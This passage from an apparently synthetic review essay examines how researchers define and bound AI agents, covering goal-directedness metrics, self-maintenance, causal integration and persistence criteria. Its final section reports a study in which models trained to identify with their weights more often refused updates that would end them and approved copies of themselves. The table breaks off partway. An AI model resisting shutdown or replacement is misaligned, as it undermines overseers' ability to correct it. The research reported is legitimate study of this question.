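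They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blows the player towards it. They first mixed random moves into the player's policy. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the game's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 80% they were close to zero. They then enlarged the goal and measured policies that were optimal for it:

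| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies do well at it. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, though not the small rise at the end. The right-hand column stays high because the player always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the player's moves better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search failed to find a utility function that scores as well as the true one.

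The goal that best predicts a system may therefore differ from the goal that its designers gave it. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through some intermediate one, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate outcome. This helps when the final outcome can't be observed, but it means that the score doesn't separate ends from means, which the causal experiment is meant to do.

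### What the boundary fixes

Both methods need a boundary before they can start. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with given inputs and outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that someone has chosen the variables. The boundary determines which outputs count as decisions, what information those decisions can use, and which events are outcomes the system could value.

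The mouse's score can depend heavily on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose its brain always sends the command to go towards the cheese, but its legs go the wrong way one time in five. If the boundary encloses the whole mouse, the decision is the movement, and the score is 0.19. If it encloses only the brain, the decision is the command, and the legs are an unreliable part of the environment. The brain always gives the best possible command, so the score is 0.69.

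Now suppose the legs work perfectly but the nose is wrong one time in five, and the brain always follows the nose. The whole mouse receives the true position of the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, so it scores 0.19. The brain receives only the nose's signal, and following it is the best policy available, so the brain again scores 0.69.

The effect on outcomes is clearest for a thermostat. If the heater is outside the boundary, its state is an outcome the thermostat brings about, and a utility function that rewards a hot heater in a cold room predicts that state perfectly. If the heater is inside the boundary, switching it on is one of the system's own actions. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so scoring it this way shows nothing. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness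 towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. Measuring the goal-directedness of the weights alone requires an outcome beyond that text, such as a change to a file.

Choosing the boundary with the highest score is not enough to settle where the boundary should be. For the mouse, the brain would have the highest score, but so would any smaller part that reliably passes on the brain's command. In other cases, this method would favour large systems, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Comparing systems of different sizes would require an additional rule, which MEG does not supply.

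### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching a system or by looking inside it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures are technical. For instance, if there is no cheese in the maze, a random walk is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MEG gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which they point out is also the maximum possible score in that maze. This seems harmless if the score measures evidence, since nothing a mouse does in a maze without cheese could be evidence that it wants cheese.

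The objection about the goal's level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or only to keep it from another mouse. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. In each case, the same behaviour fits all of these goals, and one can always add another condition.

Other researchers have studied this problem mathematically through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out a system's reward function from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) review some of the results in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter who can design new environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and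 generalises perfectly. Bellot and others proved strict limits on what we can infer about a system's goals when its internal picture of the world differs from the world itself. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet Amin and Singh's conditions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the causal models behind MEG treat everything except one agent as an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice watch each other while racing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other reasons. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Drawing one boundary around both mice would remove the difficulty, but the score would then apply to the pair rather than to each mouse.

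Looking inside a system avoids some of these problems but raises others. Systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a signature of cheese-seeking found in one mouse may be missing in another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

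This result is weak evidence about goals in general. The tasks were artificial sorting problems, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. They also looked at raw weights, whereas most such work examines a network's *activations*, the values it computes while processing an input. Arghal and colleagues examined the activations of a language model moving through a maze and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. But a system can represent where something is without having the goal of reaching it, so the map alone doesn't refute the sceptics.

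The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard accepts much of their argument. Like a velocity, a score can depend on a frame and still be a fact. Anyone who uses the same boundary, variables, candidate goal and situations will find that the mouse scores 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard write that a score indicates how well a formal model fits a system. They deny only that it reveals an underlying property of the system alone, and they are open to using such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions.

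A defender of the prediction view can also say that the difference between two goals matters to a predictor only if they would lead to different behaviour in some situation, and we can test for the difference by creating that situation. For example, putting yellow soap in the maze would help to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants yellow things. No finite number of tests rules out every alternative, which is a serious limitation for safety because two goals may lead to the same behaviour in every test and different behaviour later. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the range of situations measured, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places.

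*Agents without Agency*, by the social scientists Timaite and Castelle, goes further and treats agency as something that people attribute to one another and to machines, and that nobody can locate in an individual or quantify. Timaite and Castelle would study when and why people start treating an AI system as an agent. That is a good question, but it is separate from whether treating the system as an agent helps people predict it.

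### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that most earlier measures in AI confuse having a goal with being good at achieving it. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has. If $R_\pi$ is the system's reward, $R_0$ the reward from acting at random, and $\Pi_c$ the set of policies with the same relevant abilities as the system, then

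$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

A score of 1 means that the system does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Under this definition, the mouse with the unreliable nose scores 1 wherever we draw the boundary, provided we count the nose's errors as a limit on the mouse's abilities. The observer now has to decide which failures come from limits on ability and which from a lack of effort.

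To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues broke tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. A separate test asked only for the height of one block. They used the errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. With four blocks to choose from, random towers average 15 cm. A model that could average 16.8 cm but averaged 16.2 would score $1.2/1.8 \approx 0.67$, its actual improvement over random divided by the improvement it was capable of.

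Other tasks required the model to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program altered 20% of the model's actions at random and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take several readings.

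The scores did not simply track performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified tower but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. Longer prompts did not fully explain the shortfall in the Gemini models, the only ones checked. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

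The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. They call the models "non-scaffolded", but each one ran in a simple loop that carried out its actions and returned the results. They varied the weights but never this thin scaffold, which makes it hard to establish that the property is intrinsic. A scaffold that answered every request to measure a block with the average of twenty readings would make the model almost equally accurate in both settings, and would probably close much of the gap without any change to the weights.

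Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A developer may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and such a model could be pursuing that goal effectively when it stops measuring early. The low scores therefore don't show that the models lacked goals.

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its internals. The model moved through grid mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze always visible. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more crowded, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

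The model also moved towards keys when they were useless. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key. An observer might say that the model has a weak second goal of collecting keys, or that it has a habit left over from training on games in which keys matter. Both descriptions fit these runs. Telling them apart would require checking whether the model goes out of its way for a key when doing so makes the goal harder to reach, or when the key looks different.

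Arghal and colleagues can compare the model's moves with the map they recovered from its activations as well as with the real maze. The moves were broadly consistent with that map. This comparison in effect draws a boundary inside the weights, with the map on one side and the choice of move on the other. A move that is wrong for the real maze may be right for the maze as the model represents it, much as the brain of the mouse with the bad nose chose well given the information it had.

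## The view that one boundary is privileged

The prediction view and the causal experiment both start from a boundary someone has already drawn. Other researchers think a system's own organisation determines its boundary, so an observer can get it wrong, much as a botanist would be wrong to count an oak and the ivy climbing it as one plant. Friston's followers hoped Markov blankets would supply such a boundary, but most systems have too many of them, though a stricter criterion might leave only one.

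### Systems that produce themselves

Abel and colleagues loosened the 2009 account of agency from which they adapted their four conditions. In their version, individuality requires only a boundary, which an observer can put in many places. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate the original, which has three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
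- *Normativity*: this process determines what is good or bad for the system.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system, and not its surroundings, is the source of what it does, and it regulates its exchanges with the surroundings according to its own norms.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism produces the molecules that keep the metabolism running, along with the membrane that holds them together. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of how they affect this process, so no observer has to assign the bacterium a goal. One finds the boundary by tracing which processes keep one another going and drawing a line around them. The third condition rules out events that merely benefit the system. For example, a nurse may move a patient in ways that help the patient recover, but these movements are not the patient's actions.

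Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT clearly fails the first two conditions. People build and maintain it, and its operation does nothing to keep it in existence. They also find it hard to say what the system would be, since the candidates include the text passing through the network, the network itself, and the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing. The model's norms come from a training objective that other people chose. It can often find mistakes in its own output when asked, but they argue that it does not detect them otherwise.

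The third condition is less clear-cut. A model that only answers prompts is reactive, but one that takes its own earlier output as input partly shapes what it does next. A scaffold with memory and tools strengthens this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and steers himself with notes and photographs. They still deny that a scaffold makes the product an agent, because the notes don't give it norms of its own.

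This criterion therefore selects the human operators, each of whom is a self-maintaining agent, rather than the weights or the model plus scaffold. It might also select the firm that runs the product, since the servers earn the customer payments that keep them running. Barandiaran and Almendros do not argue for this, though they do say that language models depend on human writing, labour and energy for their very constitution. The boundary would move inwards if a product had to act to keep itself running and its goals arose from that need. It is unclear how much of its own upkeep the product would have to manage, since even a bacterium relies on sugar it didn't make, just as a product that paid for its own servers would still rely on chips it didn't make.

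Writing with a language model raises a different difficulty. A notebook extends a writer's memory, but the writer still decides what goes into it. A program that completes her sentences as she types, using her earlier documents, can produce words that she accepts as her own without having thought of them first. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms partly between the person and the machine. They still regard the writer as the only autonomous agent, but they also hold that a person's habits can form a self-sustaining network that runs through brain, body and environment. A habit of writing with the program could be part of that network. The boundary would then be at the writer's skin if it is drawn around her metabolism, but further out if it is drawn around her habits. Self-maintenance is the criterion in both cases, so an observer who wants a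 single boundary still has to choose a scale.

### Borders drawn by causes

Integrated information theory rules out multiple overlapping boundaries. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory to explain consciousness, but its method for finding a system's border applies more widely. The method measures the causal power of a candidate set of elements, meaning how much the set's present state constrains its own past and future. It then finds the cut through the set that reduces this power least. If even this cut destroys a lot of causal power, the set is highly integrated. Where candidate sets overlap, the theory keeps the one with the highest integration and excludes the others.

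A small example shows how this can pick out a boundary. Elements $A$ and $B$ each copy the other's last state, and $C$ copies $A$, but neither copies $C$. If each element is on or off, $A$ and $B$ together determine two bits of their own next state. Blocking $B$'s influence on $A$ makes $A$ unpredictable and loses one of those bits, and blocking $A$'s influence on $B$ does the same to $B$. $C$ has no influence on $A$ or $B$, so blocking influence in that direction loses nothing. The three elements together therefore have no integration, and the boundary falls around $A$ and $B$.

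In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) used related tools on simulated creatures called animats. An animat slides along the bottom of a grid and has to catch or avoid falling blocks, depending on their size. Its brain has at most eight binary nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The researchers evolved 50 populations under each of three conditions for 30,000 generations. In the baseline condition, animats had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. The second condition removed a sensor, and the third kept both sensors but used four sizes of block.

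For each move, they looked for the earlier state of the sensors and hidden nodes about which the motors' state carried the most information, beyond what its parts carried separately. In one move to the right, one motor switched on because a sensor was on and two hidden nodes were off (a causal strength of 0.415 bits). The other motor stayed off because a sensor and a hidden node were both on (1.415 bits). An inactive node can therefore be part of a cause, and a node connected directly to a motor may contribute nothing to a particular move.

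Juel and colleagues expected hidden nodes to contribute more in the harder conditions. This was true of the animats with one sensor, at least among the 11 populations out of 50 that learned the task well. In the condition with four block sizes, the hidden nodes' causal strength was lower than in the baseline, although the causes were spread over more nodes. Both harder conditions differed from the baseline only when the team traced each move back through as many as 15 earlier steps. The extent to which an action comes "from within" can therefore depend on how far back one traces its causes.

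The study takes each animat's border as given, so it doesn't test the rule for finding borders. The rule would probably draw a smaller border. The hidden nodes can't affect the sensors, which only the falling blocks set, and the motors can't affect the hidden nodes, because the program resets the motors before every update. An integrated set requires influence in both directions, so it could include at most the four hidden nodes. That may be sensible for a theory of consciousness, but it is odd for a theory of agency, since it leaves out the sensors and motors the animat uses to perceive and act.

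The rule is odder still for a deployed language model. Within one pass through the network, information flows only from input to output, so no feedback loop integrates it. More importantly, supporters of the theory apply it to physical causes, not to software, so the relevant elements are circuits in the chips. The border could fall around a small cluster of circuits that matches no part of the product. Running the same weights and scaffold on chips with much more feedback could produce a different border without changing any output. The search is also impossible at this scale, because eight elements already form 255 candidate sets and each further element roughly doubles that number.

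### Information carried into the future

The evolutionary theorist David Krakauer and colleagues define individuality by how much information a system carries from its past into its future. Their measure treats individuality as a matter of degree and doesn't require the system to be alive. If $S_t$ is the system's state at time $t$ and $E_t$ is its environment's, then

$$I(S_{t+1}; S_t, E_t) = I(S_{t+1}; S_t) + I(S_{t+1}; E_t \mid S_t).$$

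The left-hand side is the total information that the current states of the system and its environment provide about the system's next state. The first term on the right is the information from the system's own state, and the second is what the environment adds. A system is more of an individual when the first term is large. Krakauer and colleagues also use variants that treat information shared by the system and its environment differently.

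Suppose a scaffold stores the user's last ten messages, each of which is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. At the next step, it will keep the latest nine and add the user's next message. The store's current state therefore provides nine bits about its next state, and the environment provides one. If the store held only two messages, its current state and the environment would each provide one bit.

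The frozen weights score zero. Their future is perfectly predictable, but because they never vary, there is no uncertainty and so no information to carry forward. Adding them to the store leaves its score at nine bits. The measure therefore ranks the scaffold's memory above the weights, and gives the memory alone the same score as the whole product. Training would change this, because the weights would then vary and each version would depend heavily on the one before.

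Widening the boundary to include the user's decision about the next message raises the score from nine bits to ten. Adding variables to a system never lowers the first term, so the largest system does at least as well as any of its parts. Choosing one boundary therefore requires a further rule, such as stopping when extra parts bring little gain, and someone has to set the threshold.

### Systems that change their own rules

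Kagan and colleagues don't claim to locate the agent exactly, but their necessary condition for agency would at least rule some candidates out. They divide systems into three classes by how each transforms its inputs. With input $I_t$, response $R_t$ and random error $\varepsilon_t$, a Class I system only rescales its input:

$$R_t = \alpha_t I_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ may drift over time but doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation $\mathcal{T}$, which can filter or reshape the input and may depend on a memory of earlier inputs:

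$$R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t] + \varepsilon_t.$$

In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes in response to what the system has done:

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t).$$

Only Class III systems can be agents. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat, a memristor and an adaptive memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. When they drove the ordinary memristor with a regular wave and plotted its output against its input, the plot traced the same loop repeatedly, which shows memory but no adaptation. The adaptive memristor's loop shifted gradually, and the mismatch in timing between its input and output reversals slowly grew.

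These tests have the advantage of being easy to repeat on very different kinds of hardware, but the resulting class depends on where the boundary is drawn. The adaptive version multiplies the incoming signal by an adjustable factor, adds an adjustable offset, and passes the result to an ordinary memristor. The system is in Class III if the boundary encloses all of this, but in Class II if it encloses only the memristor, with the adjusted signal as the input.

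The class also depends on the difference between a state and a rule. An ordinary memristor's resistance changes all the time, but Kagan and colleagues put it in Class II because the law governing the change is fixed. The laws governing the adjustable factor and offset are fixed too. One can always treat $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's state and write a single unchanging rule:

$$(R_t, \mathcal{T}_{t+1}) = F(\mathcal{T}_t, I_t, \varepsilon_t).$$

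The same choice determined whether the language model steering the mouse counted as having changed its policy or only as having read a longer list. Kagan and colleagues classify even the thermostat inconsistently, listing on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II. The device in their simulation multiplies its input by a factor that switches between two values on a fixed timetable, regardless of the input.

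They don't classify language models, but their equations suggest how some would be classified. A model with frozen weights answering a single prompt applies a fixed transformation, so it fails the condition. A model with a scaffold passes if the stored text counts as part of its rule and fails if the text counts as a state. Including the training process puts the system in Class III, and so does including the operators, because human brains are in that class. A system takes the class of the highest-order process it contains, so widening the boundary can never lower its class. A shed with a mouse in it passes because the mouse does, so the condition can rule out boundaries that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide.

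### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares language-model products with brains, in which prediction evolved as an aid to controlling the body. Newer circuits in the brain mostly adjust older ones, and each layer has its own internal state and feedback. A language-model agent, unlike a brain, has a narrow channel between prediction and control, because the model was trained to predict text and engineers later attached it to a runtime that acts. All information about permissions, memory or stopping rules reaches the model as text or in some other format that both the model and the runtime can read. The paper calls this division between prediction and control the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

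To apply the idea, one lists the functions that connect predictions to actions and identifies which part carries out each. These functions include setting goals, granting permissions, updating memory, checking results and recovering from errors. The paper describes three designs along these lines. The last column shows the smallest boundary that would contain most of the control, which is an inference from the paper, not one of its claims.

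| Design | Where control sits | Boundary containing most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded service, which advises but doesn't act | Mostly with people and institutions | Model, scaffold and operators |
| Cartesian agent, the usual design now | Shared between the model and the runtime | Model and scaffold |
| Integrated agent | Mostly in the learned system | Model |

Training can shift functions such as stopping and retrying from the runtime to the model, so a product can move between the rows without any visible change. The same messages still cross the boundary between runtime and model, but the model now controls more of the process. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, which hides the boundary from users without removing it.

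This proposal has some empirical support. If control depends on messages in a fixed format, changing the format should change behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. The paper cites studies that found this. The paper also warns that poor tools can hide what a model can do, so that a small repair to the runtime makes the product much more capable. Both effects would be hard to understand if the boundary were drawn around the weights alone.

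But the cut runs through the middle of a control system, so it doesn't show where that system ends. One could call the model an agent and the runtime its body, or call the two together an agent with an unusual internal division. The paper supports neither reading, since it describes the cut as a feature of the architecture and makes no claim about minds. It also doesn't weight the control functions it lists. If the user sets the goal, the runtime grants permissions and the model decides when to stop, someone has to judge which of these matters most.

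### The same agent from one session to the next

Perrier and Bennett approach the boundary through identity over time. Before asking whether something plans or pursues goals, they argue, we have to be able to pick it out and find it again. They set four conditions:

| Condition | What an observer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | Distinguish the agent from its environment and from other agents |
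| Continuity | Follow the same agent through a single run |
| Persistence | Recognise the same agent in separate runs |
| Consistency | Describe the agent and its aims without contradiction |

A bare model does badly on all four. It keeps nothing between calls, it may answer the same question differently each time, and a small change of wording can alter the answer. Resending the stored conversation helps with continuity, but continuity then depends on whoever selects and shortens the text. An external memory can link separate sessions, and a log of tool calls gives an observer a record to use in recognising the agent. Perrier and Bennett think that such additions reduce the problem but do not solve it, because everything still passes through a model whose output may contradict its own records.

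The criterion favours a boundary around the model, its scaffold and one particular memory store. Sharing or exchanging memories would make this boundary harder to draw. Two products that use the same weights and partly overlapping stores could be two agents or two views of one. Updating the weights while keeping the store raises a similar question, as does copying the store to another model. The answer depends on which features have to stay the same, and Perrier and Bennett say that this varies with context. They note that a corporation persists through stable legal practices. A firm could likewise give each deployed agent an account, a name and a record of its commitments, and the boundary would then depend on an institution as much as on the software.

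Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also make an agent's past central, but they care less about whether others can recognise it. On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and its actions change all three. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents. They thought a system might qualify if it combined an architecture for simulated characters that remember their experiences with tools like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Their criterion therefore places the boundary around the model, its scaffold and its memory, and doesn't require the combined system to keep itself alive.

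### Whether the criteria agree

By nearly all the criteria here, frozen weights that answer one prompt at a time are not an agent. They maintain nothing, carry no information forward, have a fixed rule and leave nothing by which to recognise them later. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the criteria exclude the weights for the same reason, that they don't change in use. The prediction view doesn't require change, so it can count a frozen network as an agent.

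They disagree about almost everything wider:

| Criterion | Boundary in a typical product today | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | The operators, or perhaps the whole firm | A product that must act to keep itself running |
| Causal integration | Some cluster of circuits | Different chips |
| Information carried forward | At least the stored text | Training, or erasing the memory |
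| Changing rules | At least the training process or the operators, if stored text is a state | Counting the stored text as part of the rule |
| Locus of control | Model and scaffold | Training that moves control into the weights, or more human approval |
| Persistence | Model, scaffold and one memory store | Shared, swapped or copied memories |

The disagreement extends beyond AI to more familiar systems. Barandiaran and Almendros treat a bacterium as a model case of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but seem to react according to the kind of organism they are, not what they have learned from their own experience, so on their account a bacterium is not an agent. The two pairs could agree on every fact about the bacterium and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

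Choosing a criterion therefore looks much like choosing a frame. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that characterising agency beyond mere performance takes some commitment to a theoretical framework. They also acknowledge that language models could easily count as agents under *computational representationalism*, which defines the mind by how it processes representations of the world. They reject that framework because they think it can't distinguish an action from any other output. A relativist could accept their whole analysis but hold that it is relative to a self-maintenance account of agency.

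Still, these criteria somewhat weaken the relativist's position, because an observer who has adopted one can't put the boundary wherever they like. Someone who accepts self-maintenance has to exclude the frozen weights, and someone who looks for the locus of control has to examine the product's code and training. The observer has fewer choices left, but they are not trivial. They include a scale for self-maintenance, a stopping rule for information, and a line between states and rules for the three classes.

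### Justifying a criterion by what it explains

A realist can reply that scientists often choose criteria without making their subject a matter of perspective. Chemists once ordered the elements by atomic weight, which puts iodine before tellurium. But iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine, and it falls into their column only if tellurium comes first. Ordering by atomic number, the count of protons in the nucleus, solves the problem and also explains why the columns exist. Chemists had to choose between weight and number, but they chose number because of what it explained, and nobody concludes that an element's identity therefore depends on the observer.

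Kagan and colleagues defend their hierarchy roughly on the grounds that it should help predict what cultures of living neurons can learn to do, allow comparisons between brains and machines, and contribute to judgements about moral status, though they think moral status also requires consciousness. These are sensible tests, but the hierarchy has yet to pass them. The simulations show that the measurements can distinguish three devices built to be different, but not that knowing a system's class helps predict anything else about it.

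Other criteria explain more. Self-maintenance explains why sugar is good for a bacterium, whereas a boundary drawn for an observer's convenience doesn't. The location of control explains why a change in prompt format can alter what a product does. However, neither criterion explains much of what the other does. Knowing that a product doesn't maintain itself won't help an engineer find out why it stopped halfway through a task, and the Cartesian cut has nothing to do with what makes food good for an organism.

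Atomic number became the basis for classifying elements because it accounted for many of their properties at once. To privilege a single boundary around agents, a realist would need a similar criterion, one that picked out systems that also tended to adapt as a unit, to be predictable from their goals and to remain recognisable over time. Researchers could look for one by swapping an AI product's model, scaffold and memory one at a time and checking which of these three features survive each swap. If the features survived or disappeared together, there would be a strong case that the boundary is a property of the system. If one feature depended on the weights, another on the memory and a third on the operators, the realist could still defend a different boundary for each purpose, but would have to give up the claim that one of them is privileged.

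## The view that several overlapping agents are equally real

Pluralists about agency hold that many boundaries enclose real agents, so they don't need a privileged boundary. On their view, these agents can overlap or sit inside one another, and finding several in one place isn't evidence against any of them. Similarly, a town can lie in a river basin, a diocese and a postal district at the same time, and this doesn't make the river basin a matter of opinion.

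The philosopher Mark Sprevak defends this view in *What realism about agents requires* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, who had argued that Markov blankets must either supply a single principled boundary or be merely useful tools. Sprevak rejects that choice, arguing that people, groups, nations, brain regions and single cells can all count as agents and that their boundaries cut across one another. We should therefore expect any theory of agents to yield many boundaries, he concludes.

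Sprevak argues that we have to say what sort of agent we mean before we can ask where it ends. Bruineberg and colleagues objected that Friston counted only electrochemical influences in his simulated soup, but Sprevak thinks such choices determine which sort of agent is being studied, because different sorts of agent have different kinds of stability. He compares them to choosing what to average. Suppose a woman drinks two 30 ml espressos on Monday and one 300 ml mug of coffee on Tuesday. She averages 1.5 cups a day, or 180 ml. She drank more cups on Monday but a larger volume on Tuesday. These are all facts about her, even though someone had to decide what to count.

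A relativist could accept most of the pluralist view, since "an agent of kind $K$" is close to "an agent in frame $F$". But pluralists think that choosing $K$ only selects which of many existing agents to talk about. They therefore need a way to tell when a choice has selected no agent at all, and having a Markov blanket can't be the test because almost everything has one.

### Real patterns and nested agents

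In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. The description can be imperfect, as long as it is still shorter than the list after corrections are added. On this view, the intentional stance works because it picks up real patterns in behaviour.

Two different patterns can pass this test on the same data. Suppose a record contains 1,000 binary digits, so that listing it takes 1,000 bits. One observer has a rule that takes almost no space to state but gets 10% of the digits wrong. Correcting the errors takes about

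$$1000 \times \left(-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9\right) \approx 469 \text{ bits}.$$

A second observer's rule gets only 5% wrong, which reduces the corrections to 286 bits, but the rule itself takes 183 bits to state, so the total is again 469. Both descriptions are less than half as long as the list, and their length gives no reason to prefer either rule. Dennett thought the same could happen when two people attribute different beliefs and desires to someone. If both predict equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

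This view is better grounded than calling agents useful fictions, because a truly random record has no short description, whatever the observer hopes to find. But the observer still has to choose the data, and that choice can imply a boundary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *grokking the intentional stance* goes further, claiming that there is never an observer-independent fact about whether one thing "is" another. If so, rocks would be as frame-dependent as agents, so frame-dependence would not be special to agency.

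Dennett's test admits tides and weather fronts as well as agents. The biologist Michael Levin's 2019 paper *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* uses a more specific criterion, characterising an agent by how far away in space and time it can measure and try to control events. A bacterium regulates its immediate surroundings over a short time, while a tissue may work for weeks towards a limb of the right size. A cell can be an agent on the smaller scale and part of an agent on the larger one.

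The boundaries Levin draws around agents can also move. Cells in a tissue exchange electrical and chemical signals through small channels. Levin suggests that a cancer cell has lost this connection, returned to the goals of a single cell and begun to treat the rest of the body as its environment. In experiments on tadpoles, his laboratory reduced tumour formation by changing the voltage across cell membranes, even though the cancer-causing gene remained active. This shows that electrical signalling affects whether cells grow as part of a body. Showing that the tissue has a goal requires a further argument, but the boundary at least corresponds to something experimenters can change.

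Nesting can extend beyond the body. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021) propose criteria based on Markov blankets. By these criteria, the mind has boundaries at several scales, some of which include objects in the environment.

### Boundaries that a system draws for itself

The accounts discussed so far leave the selection to an outside observer. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) instead proposes *internal perspectivalism*, which holds that agents are real in a way that depends on their own perspective. To be an agent, a system must be able to have a certain kind of perspective. Winning treats this ability as more basic than having goals or representations, and he tries to show how simple biological mechanisms can give rise to perspectives on how they should function. More complex control systems then allow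 perspectives closer to those of full agents.

In *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, Yon and Corlett (2022) suggest that people and other animals may use something like a Markov blanket to model the boundary between themselves and the world, whatever blankets tell scientists about organisms. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) explains that a creature that learns by intervening has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions caused. Someone who sees a barometer's needle fall, for instance, has to know whether she pushed it herself before she can expect a storm.

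A self-drawn boundary would answer the complaint that theorists put boundaries wherever suits them, but a system can be wrong about itself. A man who believes that his wishes control the traffic lights has not extended his agency to them. If his belief is mistaken, something else determines where he ends. A perspective may therefore be good evidence that an agent exists without being a reliable guide to its extent.

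### What language models represent as themselves

Language models provide an unusual test of this idea because researchers can change a model's account of itself and observe the effects. A model that says "I" could mean its weights, the process now running, or the character it plays. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, note that developers' published documents largely leave open which of these is meant. OpenAI's specification defines the assistant only as the participant the user talks to, while Anthropic's treats Claude as a character produced by a network that could also produce other characters.

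Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models to identify with each of five things, which gave them 25 versions. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what it was and when it would cease to exist. They filtered the dialogues to exclude preferences, intentions and value judgements. They then presented the models with decisions, such as whether to approve an update that would delete every copy of their current parameters. The results are averages over the five models:

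| What the model learned to identify with | Change in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Says an identical deployment is itself | Approves a copy of its own deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | – | under 1% | 15% |
| Its weights | +45 | 70% | 53% |
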